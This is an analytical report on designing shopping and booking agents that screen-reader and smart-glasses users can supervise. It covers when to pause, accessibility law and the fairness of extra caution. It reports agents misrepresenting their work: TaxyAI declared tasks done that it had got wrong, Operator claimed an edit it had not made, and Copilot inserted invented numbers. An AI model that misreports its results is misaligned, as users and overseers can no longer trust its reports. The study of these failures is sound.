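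The agent has to send a notification and the complete order to the wearer's phone, including the date, airport, fare and refund terms from the airline's page. It should also say through the glasses that the ticket is not yet booked. Otherwise the wearer may hear "It's on your phone", assume the ticket is there, and never look. If the fare is about to expire, the agent should say when.

Sometimes the agent cannot hand the decision to a phone. The phone may have run out of power, or the wearer may have left it behind to go for a run, since GlassPay allows glasses with their own internet connection. If the wearer will be home within half an hour, the earlier thresholds for speech apply, and the agent should ask aloud about the ticket and hold the transfer. If the wearer will be out all day and a delay costs $20 instead of $5, waiting is better than asking aloud only when the expected loss is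 above $39, a threshold the transfer barely passes at $40.

Glasses with a display can do better than a single spoken summary. They could show the ticket on three screens, with the date and time on the first, the airports on the second, and the price and refund terms on the third. The wearer would press a button to confirm each one. If this catches 70% of errors and costs $1, the total loss on the Denver ticket is $2.50, close to the $2 for a phone. Without a display, the agent can ask which day the wearer wants or use the airline's 24-hour hold.

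## Blind users and agents that operate a browser

A blind user cannot switch to a better screen to check a purchase, as someone wearing smart glasses can by taking out a phone. The agent can still ask the user, choose an action the user can undo, or have something else check its work. How well these options work depends on what the screen reader conveys to the user.

### Following an agent by ear

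A sighted person can easily supervise an agent. They see the pointer move and the calendar open, and can take over the mouse if the agent clicks the wrong date. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, argue that this is easy because agents point, click and type much as sighted people do. A blind user's screen reader speaks one item at a time, usually the one the user has moved to with the keyboard. If the agent fills in a field elsewhere on the page, the user hears about it only if the page or the agent announces the change.

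A blind user relies on what the agent reports while it works, a written log of its steps, and the page it leaves behind. The page is the best evidence, but some agents don't leave one that a screen reader can use. OpenAI's Operator worked in a remote browser and streamed pictures of it to the user, so a blind user could not move through the page by heading or button. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which Operator reported that it had turned a slide's background purple, although the slide was light blue. A blind user would need another tool or another person to find this mistake, which a sighted user would see at once.

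### A week of requests

Peng and colleagues gave four people an agent to use for a week. Two were totally blind and two were legally blind, a category that includes people with some sight. All four used the web in their jobs, and none had tried an agent before. The agent was TaxyAI, an open-source Chrome extension that ran on GPT-4 and kept a numbered list of its steps.

The four made 638 requests. Of these, 22 were greetings or compliments, 12 asked what a website could do, and 28 asked for something impossible, such as booking a hotel on Target's website. That left 576 tasks the agent could have done. It declared 484 of them complete, but had done only 189 correctly.

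| What happened in the 484 "completed" tasks | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did the task correctly | 189 | |
| The agent made a mistake | 113 | It added the "cheapest" item without sorting by price |
| The request left out something important | 107 | It kept the website's default travel date |
| Several options fitted the request | 75 | It picked one of several equally cheap drinks |

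The 39% success rate is out of date, because GPT-4 is an old model and agents have improved a great deal. The last two rows will stay relevant for longer. They account for 182 of the 295 failures, and in those cases the agent lacked information about what the user wanted. A better model could only guess at this from past orders.

A second model that compared the result with the request would not have helped much either. If it had caught 90% of the 113 outright mistakes and nothing else, it would have stopped about a third of the 295 failures. In the earlier hypothetical example of an automatic reviewer, 60% of wrong bookings contradicted something the user had said, compared with 38% of failures here, though many of these requests had lower stakes than a flight.

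After the week, the researchers interviewed each of the four participants about six of their tasks, three of which involved an ambiguous choice. In 95% of the ambiguous cases, the participants had not realised that there was more than one valid option. The paper doesn't give the number of cases. The interviews covered 12 ambiguous tasks, but 11 out of 12 is 92%, so the percentage must come from some other count, possibly all 182 ambiguous requests. With only four participants, the exact figure matters less than the fact that they nearly always missed the choice. They sometimes noticed when the agent had used a default for an obvious detail they had left out, such as the time of a meeting.

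The study had no sighted group, so it doesn't show how much of this came from using a screen reader. Sighted people in the pizza-order study also missed errors, even with the browser in front of them. But three drinks at the same price are hard to overlook on a screen, and a screen-reader user who never visits the results page can't find them.

All four participants still found the agent useful. In the interviews, they completed 40% of the tasks with it, at 42 seconds per task, and 25% with a screen reader alone, at 217 seconds per task. If a minute of the user's time is worth $2, the rate used for watch mode, an agent that hands a task back costs the user almost $6 in extra time, and the user may well fail at the task. An agent that refuses to act out of caution therefore costs these users more than it costs someone who can finish the task with a few clicks.

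### When Morae pauses

Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that stops when the user has a choice to make. At each step, it writes itself questions about the task, such as whether several items fit the request or whether the user has left out a date. It answers each one "yes", "no", "unanswerable" or "not important". Any "yes" means that a choice is open. Morae also judges whether it has collected enough detail for the user to choose sensibly. It then follows these rules:

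- If it has not yet applied the user's own conditions, it does that first.
- If a choice is open and it has the details, it pauses and asks.
- If a choice is open but details are missing, it looks for them.
- If no choice is open, it carries on.

If a user asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, Morae sorts the drinks by price before asking anything, because sorting may leave only one option. If three drinks tie for the lowest price, it collects their flavours and ratings, plays a tone and presents the options in a small form with proper headings and labels. An agent that asked at the start could only have asked which flavour the user wanted, without knowing what the shop had.

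The researchers tested the rule on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which contained an open choice. To succeed, an agent had to stop at exactly the step the researchers had marked, or finish without stopping if there was nothing to choose. They ran every task three times.

| | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that needed a pause | 50.8% | 65.6% |
| Tasks that needed no pause | 55.5% | 44.8% |
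| All tasks | 53.1% | 55.2% |

Morae handled about 19 more tasks than Operator among the 128 that needed a pause because the user had a choice to make, and about 14 fewer among the 128 that didn't. Estimates based on the paper's figures for pause accuracy suggest why. Morae stopped needlessly in roughly 49 of the tasks without a choice, compared with 28 for Operator. In the tasks with a choice, Morae failed to stop in time in about 36, and Operator in about 45. Operator also stopped too early more often.

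Morae succeeds on more tasks than the other agent only if more than about 42% of tasks contain an open choice. In the field study, 38% of the tasks that the agent declared complete contained one, so the two agents might succeed about equally often on everyday requests. But counting successes gives needless pauses and missed choices equal weight. The user knows when a needless pause has wasted some of their time, but probably never finds out that a missed choice put the wrong drink in the cart.

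The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the pausing rule from the effect of the model. Morae ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, while OpenAI had trained Operator's model specifically to operate software. When the researchers gave GPT-4o only a plain instruction to pause if the user's preferences were unclear, it succeeded on 18% of the tasks that needed a pause and 33% of the others. So the detailed rule improved both figures with the same model.

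Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI on shopping, calendar and document tasks. On average, they completed 5.5 of nine tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with TaxyAI. With Morae, they made about four choices that matched their preferences, compared with three with Operator. All ten preferred Morae, although it was the slowest, at 129 seconds per task against 87 for Operator. At $2 a minute, the extra time costs about $1.40, which is a lot for getting the right flavour of water but well below the $5 expected loss on the Denver ticket.

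One participant wanted Morae to show a confidence score for the options it suggested, so that they would know when to explore the page themselves. But agents tend to overestimate their chances of success, so the score could mislead the user about when to explore.

### Asking which one, and asking whether

An agent can pause to ask which of several acceptable options the user wants, or to ask whether it may do something risky. Magentic-UI's action guard and the other systems that hold back irreversible actions are built around safety, so they can fail to pause when the user only needs to choose between acceptable options.

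The agent in the field study already had a safety rule that required it to get final approval before the last step of a purchase, a deletion, a message or anything else with outside effects. But its instructions also told it not to ask before adding items to a cart, which is when it chose the sparkling water. In the 256-task test, the choice typically came up at about the fourth step of five or six. At the end, the agent might ask, "Buy one lime sparkling water for $1?" The user could approve this accurate description without learning that a better-rated cherry one cost the same.

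Some actions need only the safety pause. If a user names a file and asks the agent to delete it permanently, the user has nothing left to choose, but the agent should still check before deleting it. The Denver ticket needs both a question about the day and an approval before payment.

Under Morae's instructions, the agent must point out any value that the website has filled in by default. A flight agent could similarly disclose its own choices by beginning its final confirmation with "You didn't give a date, so I chose Tuesday." Those nine words take under four seconds to hear at an ordinary speaking pace and about one second at the 500 words a minute that some screen-reader users prefer.

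People differ in how often they want an agent to stop. One of the ten participants was happy to let it work alone, but thought other blind users might want more pauses. Peng and colleagues propose scoring each step by how much it needs a pause, then learning from each person's behaviour how high the score must be before the agent stops. A payment would be more likely to trigger a pause than scrolling. A setting the user controls would also avoid imposing the same extra caution on everyone who uses a screen reader.

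### How long a check might take

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues measured how long people take to do computer tasks themselves. Eight sighted and eight blind or low-vision people each attempted 60 tasks on a Windows laptop, such as putting a frying pan in an online cart or making a chart in Excel. The sighted group took 92 seconds per task on average and succeeded 99% of the time. The blind and low-vision group took 211 seconds and succeeded 85% of the time. (One passage of the paper gives 86.9%.)

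Blind and low-vision participants spent much of the extra time navigating. They pressed about 179 keys per task, mostly to move from one item to the next. They had the most trouble with tasks that involved several programs, where they succeeded 66% of the time. When asked to record part of the screen, all eight sighted participants succeeded by dragging a box with the mouse, while all eight blind and low-vision participants failed because they didn't know the complicated keyboard shortcuts.

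Participants who used screen readers were also more careful, waiting for the screen reader to finish before acting and often repeating an action to confirm that it had worked. The researchers call this habit "verify-before-commit" and say it slowed people down but led to fewer wrong or premature actions. Sighted participants rarely did this, because they could see the result.

None of these people was checking an agent, so the 85% is not the share of an agent's errors that a blind user would catch. The times are also only a rough guide. Reading a price takes less navigation than finding and operating a menu, so a check might take less than 2.3 times as long with a screen reader. But someone checking an agent's work has to learn the page first, while a person who has just done the task already knows it. Participants also used the researchers' laptops, most of them remotely, and two found that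 their custom shortcuts didn't work.

The ratio can still be used to adjust the earlier prices. If a sighted user checks a screen in 15 seconds at a cost of $0.50, a screen-reader user needs about 34 seconds, at a cost of $1.14. Suppose both catch 90% of errors when they can read the page. Suppose also that a user who hears only a short summary catches 40% at a cost of $1, like the driver.

| Action | Act without asking | Sighted user reads the page | Screen-reader user reads the page | User hears only a summary |
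|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch order | $1.00 | $0.60 | $1.24 | $1.60 |
| Denver ticket | $5.00 | $1.00 | $1.64 | $4.00 |
| Bank transfer | $40.00 | $4.50 | $5.14 | $25.00 |

The slower check costs the screen-reader user $0.64 more each time. That makes a question about lunch not worth asking, but it doesn't change the decision about the ticket or the transfer. An unreadable page costs far more, about $2.40 on the ticket and $20 on the transfer. So the agent should put more effort into giving the user a readable page than into saving them a few seconds.

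Developers could also try to make an agent easier to follow by having it use only the keyboard, as screen-reader users do. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, which completed 78% of the tasks when it could use a mouse and 42% when it couldn't. Newer models would do better, but lower reliability is a serious drawback, even if the steps are easier to follow. Some of the failures would have been easy to detect from the result. The agent often did all the work and then stopped without pressing "Save" or "Apply", whereas the blind and low-vision participants waited to hear "Saved" or "Added to cart".

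### Barcodes, second models and sighted helpers

Blind people have years of practice checking what AI tells them, mostly from using apps that describe photographs. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six people who use such tools. One would double-check a medicine but didn't care whether a can held Coke or Pepsi. This user applies the same reasoning as a caution threshold, without any help from the software.

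Another participant scanned the barcode on a can, then compared the product name with the AI's description. A barcode is a strong check because it doesn't depend on the model that described the can, but it takes time to find, and many things don't have one. A third approach was to take three or four photographs from different angles and trust the answer if it stayed the same. That can correct for a bad photograph, but not for a mistake the model makes every time.

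Many blind people check an AI tool's results by asking a second model. In *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026) observed 12 blind people using AI tools on spreadsheets, for instance to analyse inflation in 162 countries. According to an online summary of the study, all 12 checked the results, and nine of them did so by passing the output to a different model, which meant moving the material between tools themselves. Different models can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them sometimes gave people false confidence.

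The researchers observed 18 errors in the AI's work. Fifteen were visual, such as missing charts and wrong colours, and participants missed about half of those. The sample is small, and most of the errors in it are especially hard to find without sight. The date and price of a flight are text, so a screen-reader user should catch more mistakes in a booking, provided the screen reader can read the page.

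In *Misfitting With AI* (2024), blind participants who checked one app's answer against another's sometimes got different answers, which left them no surer than before. One participant occasionally checked colours with a sighted partner to learn when the apps were reliable. This uses the partner's time efficiently, because a few checks can guide many later decisions.

Many blind users turn to sighted people as a last resort. All but one of the participants in the spreadsheet study said they would ask a sighted person about visual work. One person whom Sakib and colleagues interviewed would call a human volunteer about money or a document if the AI behaved oddly. Users who ask for such help lose some independence and privacy, and they have to wait until someone is available.

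| Check | Main cost | When it fails | Equivalent for a flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcode | Finding and scanning it | The object has none | The airline's own confirmation email |
| Second model | Moving material between tools | Both models make the same mistake | A separate model that reads the booking page |
| Sighted helper | Waiting, privacy, independence | Nobody is free in time | Someone who reads the page before payment |

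Sakib and colleagues point out that these methods suit a single description better than a chain of actions. A user can take another photo of a can, but calling a volunteer won't stop a payment that the agent has already made. The airline's email also arrives after the purchase, so it helps only if the user can still cancel. If the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, a user who notices a wrong date in the email that evening loses no money.

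If a five-minute call to a helper costs $10 of the user's time and exposes 90% of errors, the total loss on the bank transfer is $14. That is less than the $25 for a spoken summary, but much more than the $5.14 for a page the user can read alone. On the Denver ticket, the call would cost more than it saved. An agent could therefore offer to wait for a helper before a large transfer on an inaccessible page, and otherwise let the user check.

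Users can check an AI's work more easily when they know the subject. Participants in *More Than Just Access* (2026) generally could not verify AI descriptions on their own, but one caught a wrong measurement because they already knew the field. Travellers likewise know their plans and can spot a wrong day without seeing the screen, but they are less likely to know which fare class an airline normally offers at a given price.

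Some users also blame themselves for the AI's errors. One person interviewed by Sakib and colleagues blamed wrong answers on bad lighting or holding the camera too close. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a blind user tried two or three times to follow an AI's instructions for changing a screen-reader setting, thinking they had missed something, before concluding that the instructions were wrong. Someone who blames their own wording for a wrong booking may reword the request instead of reporting the error, which would leave developers with no record of a mistake they could have used to improve the agent.

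### Programmers who supervise Copilot

Programmers have more experience than most people in supervising agents that change things. *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who use screen readers, 13 of them totally blind. Each did a programming task with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and then used it in their own work for two weeks. Copilot could answer questions, edit files, or act as an agent that edited files and ran commands by itself.

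On average, participants spent almost 12 of their 44 minutes of programming reviewing Copilot's output, more than on any other activity. They read the changed code, moved through a list of messages or opened a plain-text version of the reply. Six also asked Copilot to check its own work, which is quick but relies on the same model that may have made the mistake.

One participant read in the message list that a run had succeeded and didn't learn that the terminal, a separate window, showed an error until the interviewer pointed it out. Two others asked Copilot to copy results from the terminal into a report, and it inserted invented numbers. They had to switch back and forth between the windows to compare the figures. One of them said, "How can we verify it? It can lie."

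Copilot's announcements also caused confusion. When it needed approval to run a command, it announced "Action required" but then returned to "Progress", as if it were still working. Participants didn't know whether Copilot was waiting for them or what the command would do. The interviewers had to explain what was happening so often that one participant told them, "You are my accessibility feature." If an errand agent did this before a payment, the user might miss the question and not learn of any time limit until it had run out.

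More announcements might not have helped. One programmer was reading a reply when the announcement "Progress" interrupted, and had to listen to the sentence again. Another wanted to hear from Copilot only when it needed something. A third liked the continuous sound Copilot made while it worked, because they could do something else until the sound stopped.

During the first session, participants used the agent mode more than the other modes. Two weeks later, 12 of 15 said they often used the mode for asking questions, which changed no files without their approval, and 10 said they often used the agent. Several worried that the agent would change too much or they would overlook one of its changes. Some had other reasons for using it less, such as its slowness. The study had no sighted comparison group, but its participants cut back on an agent they found hard to check, even though they valued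 what it could do.

### Pauses, narration, readable results and undo

Pausing has the best evidence, at least for choices the user didn't know existed. With Morae, people completed more tasks and made more choices they were happy with. But Morae also added sounds, forms and an optional check by a second model, so the ten-person study can't show how much of the gain came from the pauses. Pausing to ask about preferences also doesn't catch an agent that misunderstands a clear request or presses the wrong button. Those mistakes made up 113 of the 295 failures in the field study.

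Readable results are the best remedy for such mistakes, although none of these studies tested whether people catch more planted errors when they can read the page. Participants rated their awareness of results at 6.4 out of 7 with Morae and 4.6 with Operator, and said Operator's work was hard to verify because their own screen readers couldn't access it. A link to the evidence is not enough alone. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions about technical documents, notes that references let a blind reader inspect the source but don't prove the answer right or make it practical to check. A link to a well-labelled booking page would be much more useful than one to a scanned receipt.

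Narration helps people know when to check. Morae played different sounds for clicking, typing and completing an action, and participants rated their awareness of its actions higher than with the other two agents. But narration can easily become a nuisance, as it did for Copilot's users. In *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 11 blind people used an app that describes photographs, and its answers were typically more than ten times as long as their questions. They wanted less detail when they were in a hurry and a way to verify answers when the stakes were high. An agent could meet both needs by using a short sound for routine steps and full sentences for anything the user has to decide.

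The evidence is weakest for undo. Participants in the A11y-CUA study wanted it to be easy, but the researchers didn't test whether it helped. Many of the programmers didn't know Copilot had an undo button. The tutorial didn't cover it, and it was beside the user's own message, where one participant said they rarely looked. That participant asked Copilot to undo the change instead, which seemed to work. Letting users ask for an undo is a good solution for an errand agent too, but they must first notice the mistake, and users in the field study rarely knew there was one.

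For the Denver ticket, the agent should ask for the date as soon as it finds that the user hasn't given one. Before paying, it should open the airline's page in the user's own browser, move the screen reader to the flight details and wait. A practised screen reader user can then check the terms and approve the purchase without anyone else's help.

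## Accessibility rules, and whether extra caution treats disabled users fairly

An agent could be stricter with anyone who uses a screen reader, for instance by asking twice before a payment or holding every purchase above a certain price. The main accessibility standard for websites instead requires safeguards on consequential actions for everyone, so a website can follow it without knowing who is disabled.

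### The web standard's rule on errors

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) come from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web. Rule 3.3.4 covers pages where users take on a legal commitment, make a financial transaction, change or delete their stored data, or submit answers to a test. According to W3C's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)*, at least one of these must be true:

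- **Reversible:** the user can reverse the submission.
- **Checked:** the page checks the user's entries for errors and lets the user correct them.
- **Confirmed:** the user can review, confirm and correct the information before finalising it.

One of W3C's examples is buying a non-refundable plane ticket for the wrong day. W3C says disabled people may make such mistakes more often, because someone with a reading disability may swap two digits and someone with a motor disability may hit the wrong key. The same protection covers a sighted person who taps the wrong date on a small phone.

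When an agent does the booking, the website's safeguards may not reach the user:

| Safeguard | On the airline's site | When an agent books |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Free cancellation for 24 hours | Helps only if the user learns of the mistake in time |
| Checked | The form rejects a missing surname | The form accepts the wrong day, because it is a valid date |
| Confirmed | A review page before payment | The agent may click past the page without showing it to the user |

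WCAG defines an input error as information that the page doesn't accept, such as a blank field or a date in the wrong format. An airline can therefore follow the rule and still sell the agent a ticket for Wednesday when the user asked for Tuesday. To give users the protection W3C intended, the agent would have to provide one of the safeguards itself. It could buy a ticket the user can cancel, compare the booking with the request and report any difference, or let the user review the booking in a form they can read.

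The rule requires only one safeguard, so an agent doesn't have to ask the user before every purchase. For a $20 lunch, automatically comparing the order with the user's request would satisfy the rule. But the rule also requires only one safeguard for a $2,000 bank transfer, so it gives designers a minimum, not guidance on how cautious to be when more is at stake.

A more demanding rule, 3.3.6, extends the same safeguards to every page that requires users to submit information. One reason, according to W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.6 Error Prevention (All) (Level AAA)*, is that disabled people may be more likely to make mistakes "or not notice them".

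### What European and American law require

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to products and services including online shops, consumer banking, phones and computers. Its annex requires shops to make identification, security and payment "perceivable, operable, understandable and robust" (EUR-Lex). Banks must keep their information at or below an upper-intermediate language level, and devices must give people a sufficient and flexible amount of time to respond. The Act sets general requirements and leaves the technical solutions to companies and standards bodies (Droit & Technologies, 2025).

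The annex doesn't mention AI or agents. An airline that sells to EU consumers must make its payment page accessible, but it is less clear what the company that provides the agent must do. The Act's definition of e-commerce covers services that companies provide at a distance, through websites and apps, so that consumers can make a contract. An agent that takes the order and the payment in its own app seems to fit that definition better than one that clicks through the airline's site.

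In the United States, Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public to communicate effectively with disabled people. This includes making websites and apps accessible, according to *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA* by Sommerfield, Hill and colleagues. The Justice Department has never set a uniform technical standard for these businesses, although the department, court orders and settlements have all cited WCAG. The law, passed in 1990, doesn't mention AI agents.

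The idea of effective communication is still useful for judging an agent. Suppose an agent opens a booking page full of unlabelled buttons and asks, "Is this right?" A sighted user can answer, but a blind user can't, although the agent asked both the same question.

A US appeals court considered shopping agents in August 2026, but under computer-crime law. Amazon had won an order that stopped Perplexity, an AI company, from letting its browser's assistant use Amazon's shop. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* explains that the court lifted the order because the user accesses the site, with the AI tool's help. The ruling matters to blind shoppers because a shop that can block agents can also shut out people who rely on them. It doesn't decide how an agent must present a purchase for approval.

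### W3C's draft on voice systems

W3C's document on voice systems, *Cognitive Accessibility Research Modules* (February 2026), comes closer to addressing agents because it covers AI voice assistants as well as telephone menus. It is about people with cognitive and learning disabilities, such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), Down syndrome or aphasia, rather than blind people. It is an early draft that W3C has not endorsed.

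A working copy, W3C's *Conversational Voice Systems*, lists 24 user needs. Several apply directly to an agent that asks for approval by speech:

| What the user needs | What an errand agent could do |
|---|---|
| Time to answer, for a slow speaker | Keep the question open instead of treating silence as a "no" |
| A way back after a mistake, without starting again | Change only the date when the user says "No, Wednesday" |
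| To know whether a step is complete | Say "I haven't booked it yet" |
| Not to hold several options in memory | Ask about the day, then about the fare |
| As few and as short steps as possible | Leave out questions that the user's request already answers |

The last two needs can conflict, because splitting a summary into separate questions makes each question easier but adds steps. They are also reasons not to adopt a general rule of asking disabled users more often. A second "Are you sure?" gives someone with a poor memory more to process but no new information about the ticket.

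The draft suggests two ways a system could adapt to users without needing a diagnosis. It could let them change settings in ordinary words, such as "Slow down!", and extend or turn off time limits. It could also respond to their behaviour, giving a simpler or fuller version of the prompt to someone who takes a long time to answer, while experienced users move on quickly. W3C reports that these solutions have improved voice systems for the general population, but researchers have tested only some of them with the people the draft is about.

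### The argument for stricter defaults with a screen reader

A designer might still want an agent to be more careful whenever it detects a screen reader. The argument goes like this:

1. People who use screen readers are less likely to notice an agent's mistakes.
2. Unnoticed mistakes cost more, because nobody undoes them in time.
3. So the agent should ask or wait more often when a screen reader is on.

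Whether mistakes are harder to notice depends heavily on the page. WebAIM, a US web accessibility organisation, received 1,780 responses to a survey of screen-reader users in July and August 2026. In its *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), 60% of disabled respondents rated their own skill as advanced. To find something on a long page, only 10% of all respondents would read the page through, while 68% would start by moving through the headings, which works only if the page has proper headings.

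Skill doesn't solve the problem of a badly made document. In the same survey, 86% of advanced users thought PDF files were likely to cause them significant difficulty, compared with 72% of beginners. 84% of respondents said better websites would do more for web accessibility than better assistive technology, and 16% said the reverse. WebAIM did not control who took part, and its respondents may be more skilled than most screen-reader users. Even so, their answers suggest that the agent should check whether the booking page is readable before drawing conclusions about the user.

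Using a screen reader is also a poor sign of how much someone can see. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #8 Results* (2019), nearly a quarter of respondents relied at least partly on looking at the screen, and another 4% relied mainly on braille. Some respondents were sighted people testing websites.

Unnoticed mistakes cost more, but checking also costs a screen-reader user more. At the earlier prices, checking a readable page costs a sighted user $0.50 and a screen-reader user $1.14, and exposes 90% of errors in both cases. Asking therefore becomes worthwhile when the expected loss reaches $0.56 for the sighted user and $1.27 for the screen-reader user. If both are equally likely to undo a mistake, the agent should ask the screen-reader user less often.

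This conclusion can reverse if screen-reader users notice fewer mistakes in time to undo them. Suppose sighted users undo half of all mistakes and screen-reader users undo none. The screen-reader user's expected loss is then twice as high, which doesn't quite outweigh a check that is 2.3 times as burdensome. But if sighted users undo 90% and screen-reader users 30%, the figures from the earlier example of an email sent from a desk or a car, the expected loss is seven times as high, and the agent should ask the screen-reader user more often. In that case, a readable copy of the sent email would help more than another question, because it would let the user notice the mistake too.

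Waiting is harder to defend than asking, because a delay helps only if it leads to a better check. A blind user who hears a summary now will hear the same summary half an hour later, so the delay wastes $5 whatever the stakes. An agent that waits until the user can look will never buy the ticket.

A blind user can have good reasons to wait, such as a noisy station platform, a helper who will be free at six, or a laptop at home that works better than the phone. An agent cannot infer any of these just because a screen reader is on.

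### Slower service and less control

A stricter default would give disabled people slower service than everyone else. Three extra checks a day, at 34 seconds each, add up to more than ten hours a year. Disabled users may not know that the agent treats them differently, because they don't see how it treats other people. A provider would have trouble justifying the slower service by saying that disabled users make more mistakes, especially if the provider's own inaccessible interface contributed to those mistakes.

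The National Federation of the Blind (2026), a US membership organisation, made a related argument about healthcare in a resolution that July. It called inaccessible medical systems "ableism in practice" because they make sight a condition for using them privately, safely and on equal terms. The resolution is about patient portals and similar systems, not agents, but an agent that by default delays a purchase until the user can see the page would make sight a condition in the same way.

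Extra caution can also be paternalistic, overriding adults' choices for their own good. If an agent lets a sighted person buy a non-refundable ticket in a hurry but stops a blind person who has the same information, it treats the blind person as less able to judge the risk.

W3C's accessibility group has discussed this problem for people with cognitive disabilities, for whom the case for protection is often stronger. In a session published as W3C's *Applying Trust, Scale, and Usability Factors to Standardize Voice Agent Web Integration* (2026), Len Beasley said that tools for managing money online should not become "digital parental controls". Beasley still recommended some safeguards that slow users down. Before an irreversible action, a system could ask users to pick the correct outcome from a list, since clicking "yes" can become a habit. It could also add a delay when it detects a high-risk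 situation, such as unusual spending.

Before booking the Denver ticket, an agent could ask, "If you cancel next week, how much money will you get back?" The answer would reveal a misunderstanding that a yes to "Shall I book it?" would not. Asking everyone who buys a non-refundable ticket would be an ordinary safeguard, but asking only people who use screen readers would make them pass a test that other customers don't take.

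These objections are stronger because many disabled people have few alternatives. Someone who uses an agent because a shop's website is unusable can't easily go back to the website when the agent becomes slow. Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, held focus groups with 20 people with various disabilities, many of whom were sceptical of generative AI but kept using it out of necessity. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 41% of respondents said they commonly used AI for guidance with online tasks.

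### Letting software detect a screen reader

An agent has to know that a screen reader is running before it can apply a special default. Blind people have argued for years about whether websites should have this information. In 2014, 78% of respondents to WebAIM's survey were very or somewhat comfortable with websites detecting their screen reader, and 87% were comfortable with it if it made the site more accessible. By 2019, the figures had fallen to 62.5% and 73%. WebAIM did not repeat the question in 2026.

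Marco Zehe, a blind engineer who then worked on the Firefox browser, thought most people who answered WebAIM's 2014 survey didn't know what screen reader detection would involve. In *Why screen reader detection on the web is a bad thing*, Zehe (2014) argued that detection would force screen reader users to reveal a disability to every site they visited, and would take away one of the few places where blind people could go unnoticed and be treated as equals. He also expected companies to build separate, inferior versions for blind users, like the text-only websites of the 1990s. WebAIM's respondents seem to have had little enthusiasm for such versions. In 2019, 45% seldom or never used one when it was available, up from 29% in 2014.

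Phone apps can detect a screen reader, and two companies have used this to hide features from people who use one. Karl Belanger describes both cases in the National Federation of the Blind's *Access Technology Detection as an App Permission*. When Amazon first added Alexa to its shopping app, the app hid the Alexa button if VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, was running. In May 2020, Facebook hid its avatar design tool in the same way. VoiceOver users had no sign that anything was missing. Amazon restored the button after complaints.

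Belanger also gives examples of detection that helps. Zoom sends screen readers a message when someone joins a meeting, and an app could offer text in place of a chart. An agent could likewise move the screen reader to the flight details before asking for approval. That use is hard to object to, because it gives the user more information and takes nothing away.

Belanger proposes a permission, like the one apps need to use a phone's location. Users would decide whether an app could detect their screen reader, and could withdraw the permission if the app became worse. Companies might also have to disclose any major changes they made for screen reader users.

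An agent raises a further privacy problem because it deals with other companies on the user's behalf. If it tells an airline to expect a slow confirmation because the customer is blind, the airline can store information about the customer's disability. The European Accessibility Act requires devices to protect users' privacy when they use accessibility features. The speakers at W3C's session wanted similar protection for any clue to a cognitive disability, even a request for a simplified page, and wanted such information kept on the user's device. An agent can follow that advice by doing all its checks with the user before it sends the order, so the airline receives only the order.

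### Equal protection by different means

Treating everyone identically can also be unfair. Suppose an agent shows every user the same page before buying the Denver ticket, and a screen reader can't read it. If nobody checks the purchase, the expected loss from errors is $5. A sighted user catches 90% of errors, which reduces the expected loss to $0.50. A blind user who has only the spoken summary catches 40%, which reduces it to $3, six times the sighted user's loss.

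For this reason, some disabled people's organisations ask for different ways to complete security checks. In a resolution, the American Council of the Blind (2026) urged Amazon to consistently offer several accessible ways to verify an account, so that blind, low-vision and deafblind customers don't have to depend on one. The resolution did not ask Amazon to drop the security check or let blind customers skip it.

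Ability-based design, the approach of Wobbrock and colleagues, gives a designer an order in which to try things. It holds that when an interface doesn't match what a person can do, the designer should change the interface and not expect the person to adapt. It also holds that users should be able to see and override any automatic adaptation. For an agent, this means repairing the oversight channel before restricting the action:

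1. Present the details as text with headings and labels, or find the same flight on a site that does.
2. Ask about whatever the request left open, such as the day.
3. Have a program or second model compare the order with the request.
4. Look for a ticket that the user can cancel.
5. If important details are still missing, say which ones, and let the user decide whether to go ahead.

The first four steps would help a sighted user too, and none depends on detecting a disability.

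### Thresholds that users set

Users could also choose how cautious the agent should be. During setup, it could ask everyone whether they want to check purchases by reading a page, listening to the details or getting a short summary. It could also ask for a price above which it should always get their approval. A blind person, a commuter and someone who dislikes reading might all choose to listen, so the choice wouldn't reveal who is disabled.

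Screen reader users are used to such settings. In WebAIM's 2019 survey, 92% of respondents had customised theirs at least slightly. W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Research Modules* (2026), a companion to the voice draft, describes finer control in its discussion of supported decision-making. Users choose a helper and decide what the helper may do, from giving advice to cancelling a purchase. Someone might want help buying groceries but keep cigarette purchases private. A person with bipolar disorder might set a spending limit while well that applies during a manic episode.

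The example of bipolar disorder shows why a limit may need to be hard to change on the spot, since it won't protect a user who can remove it during an episode. But the person in that example chose the restriction in advance and for their own reasons, whereas a user whose agent becomes more cautious when it detects a screen reader has not chosen that caution. W3C's draft also warns that helpers may be dishonest or controlling, and suggests regularly checking that the user still wants the arrangement.

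Users may set their own thresholds badly because they judge an agent by the mistakes they notice. Someone who misses most of them will think the agent is reliable and may set the limit too high. In the week-long study of blind users described earlier, participants almost never realised that the agent had made a choice for them. Sighted people can also misjudge an agent this way, but it is more likely when the user can't read the page.

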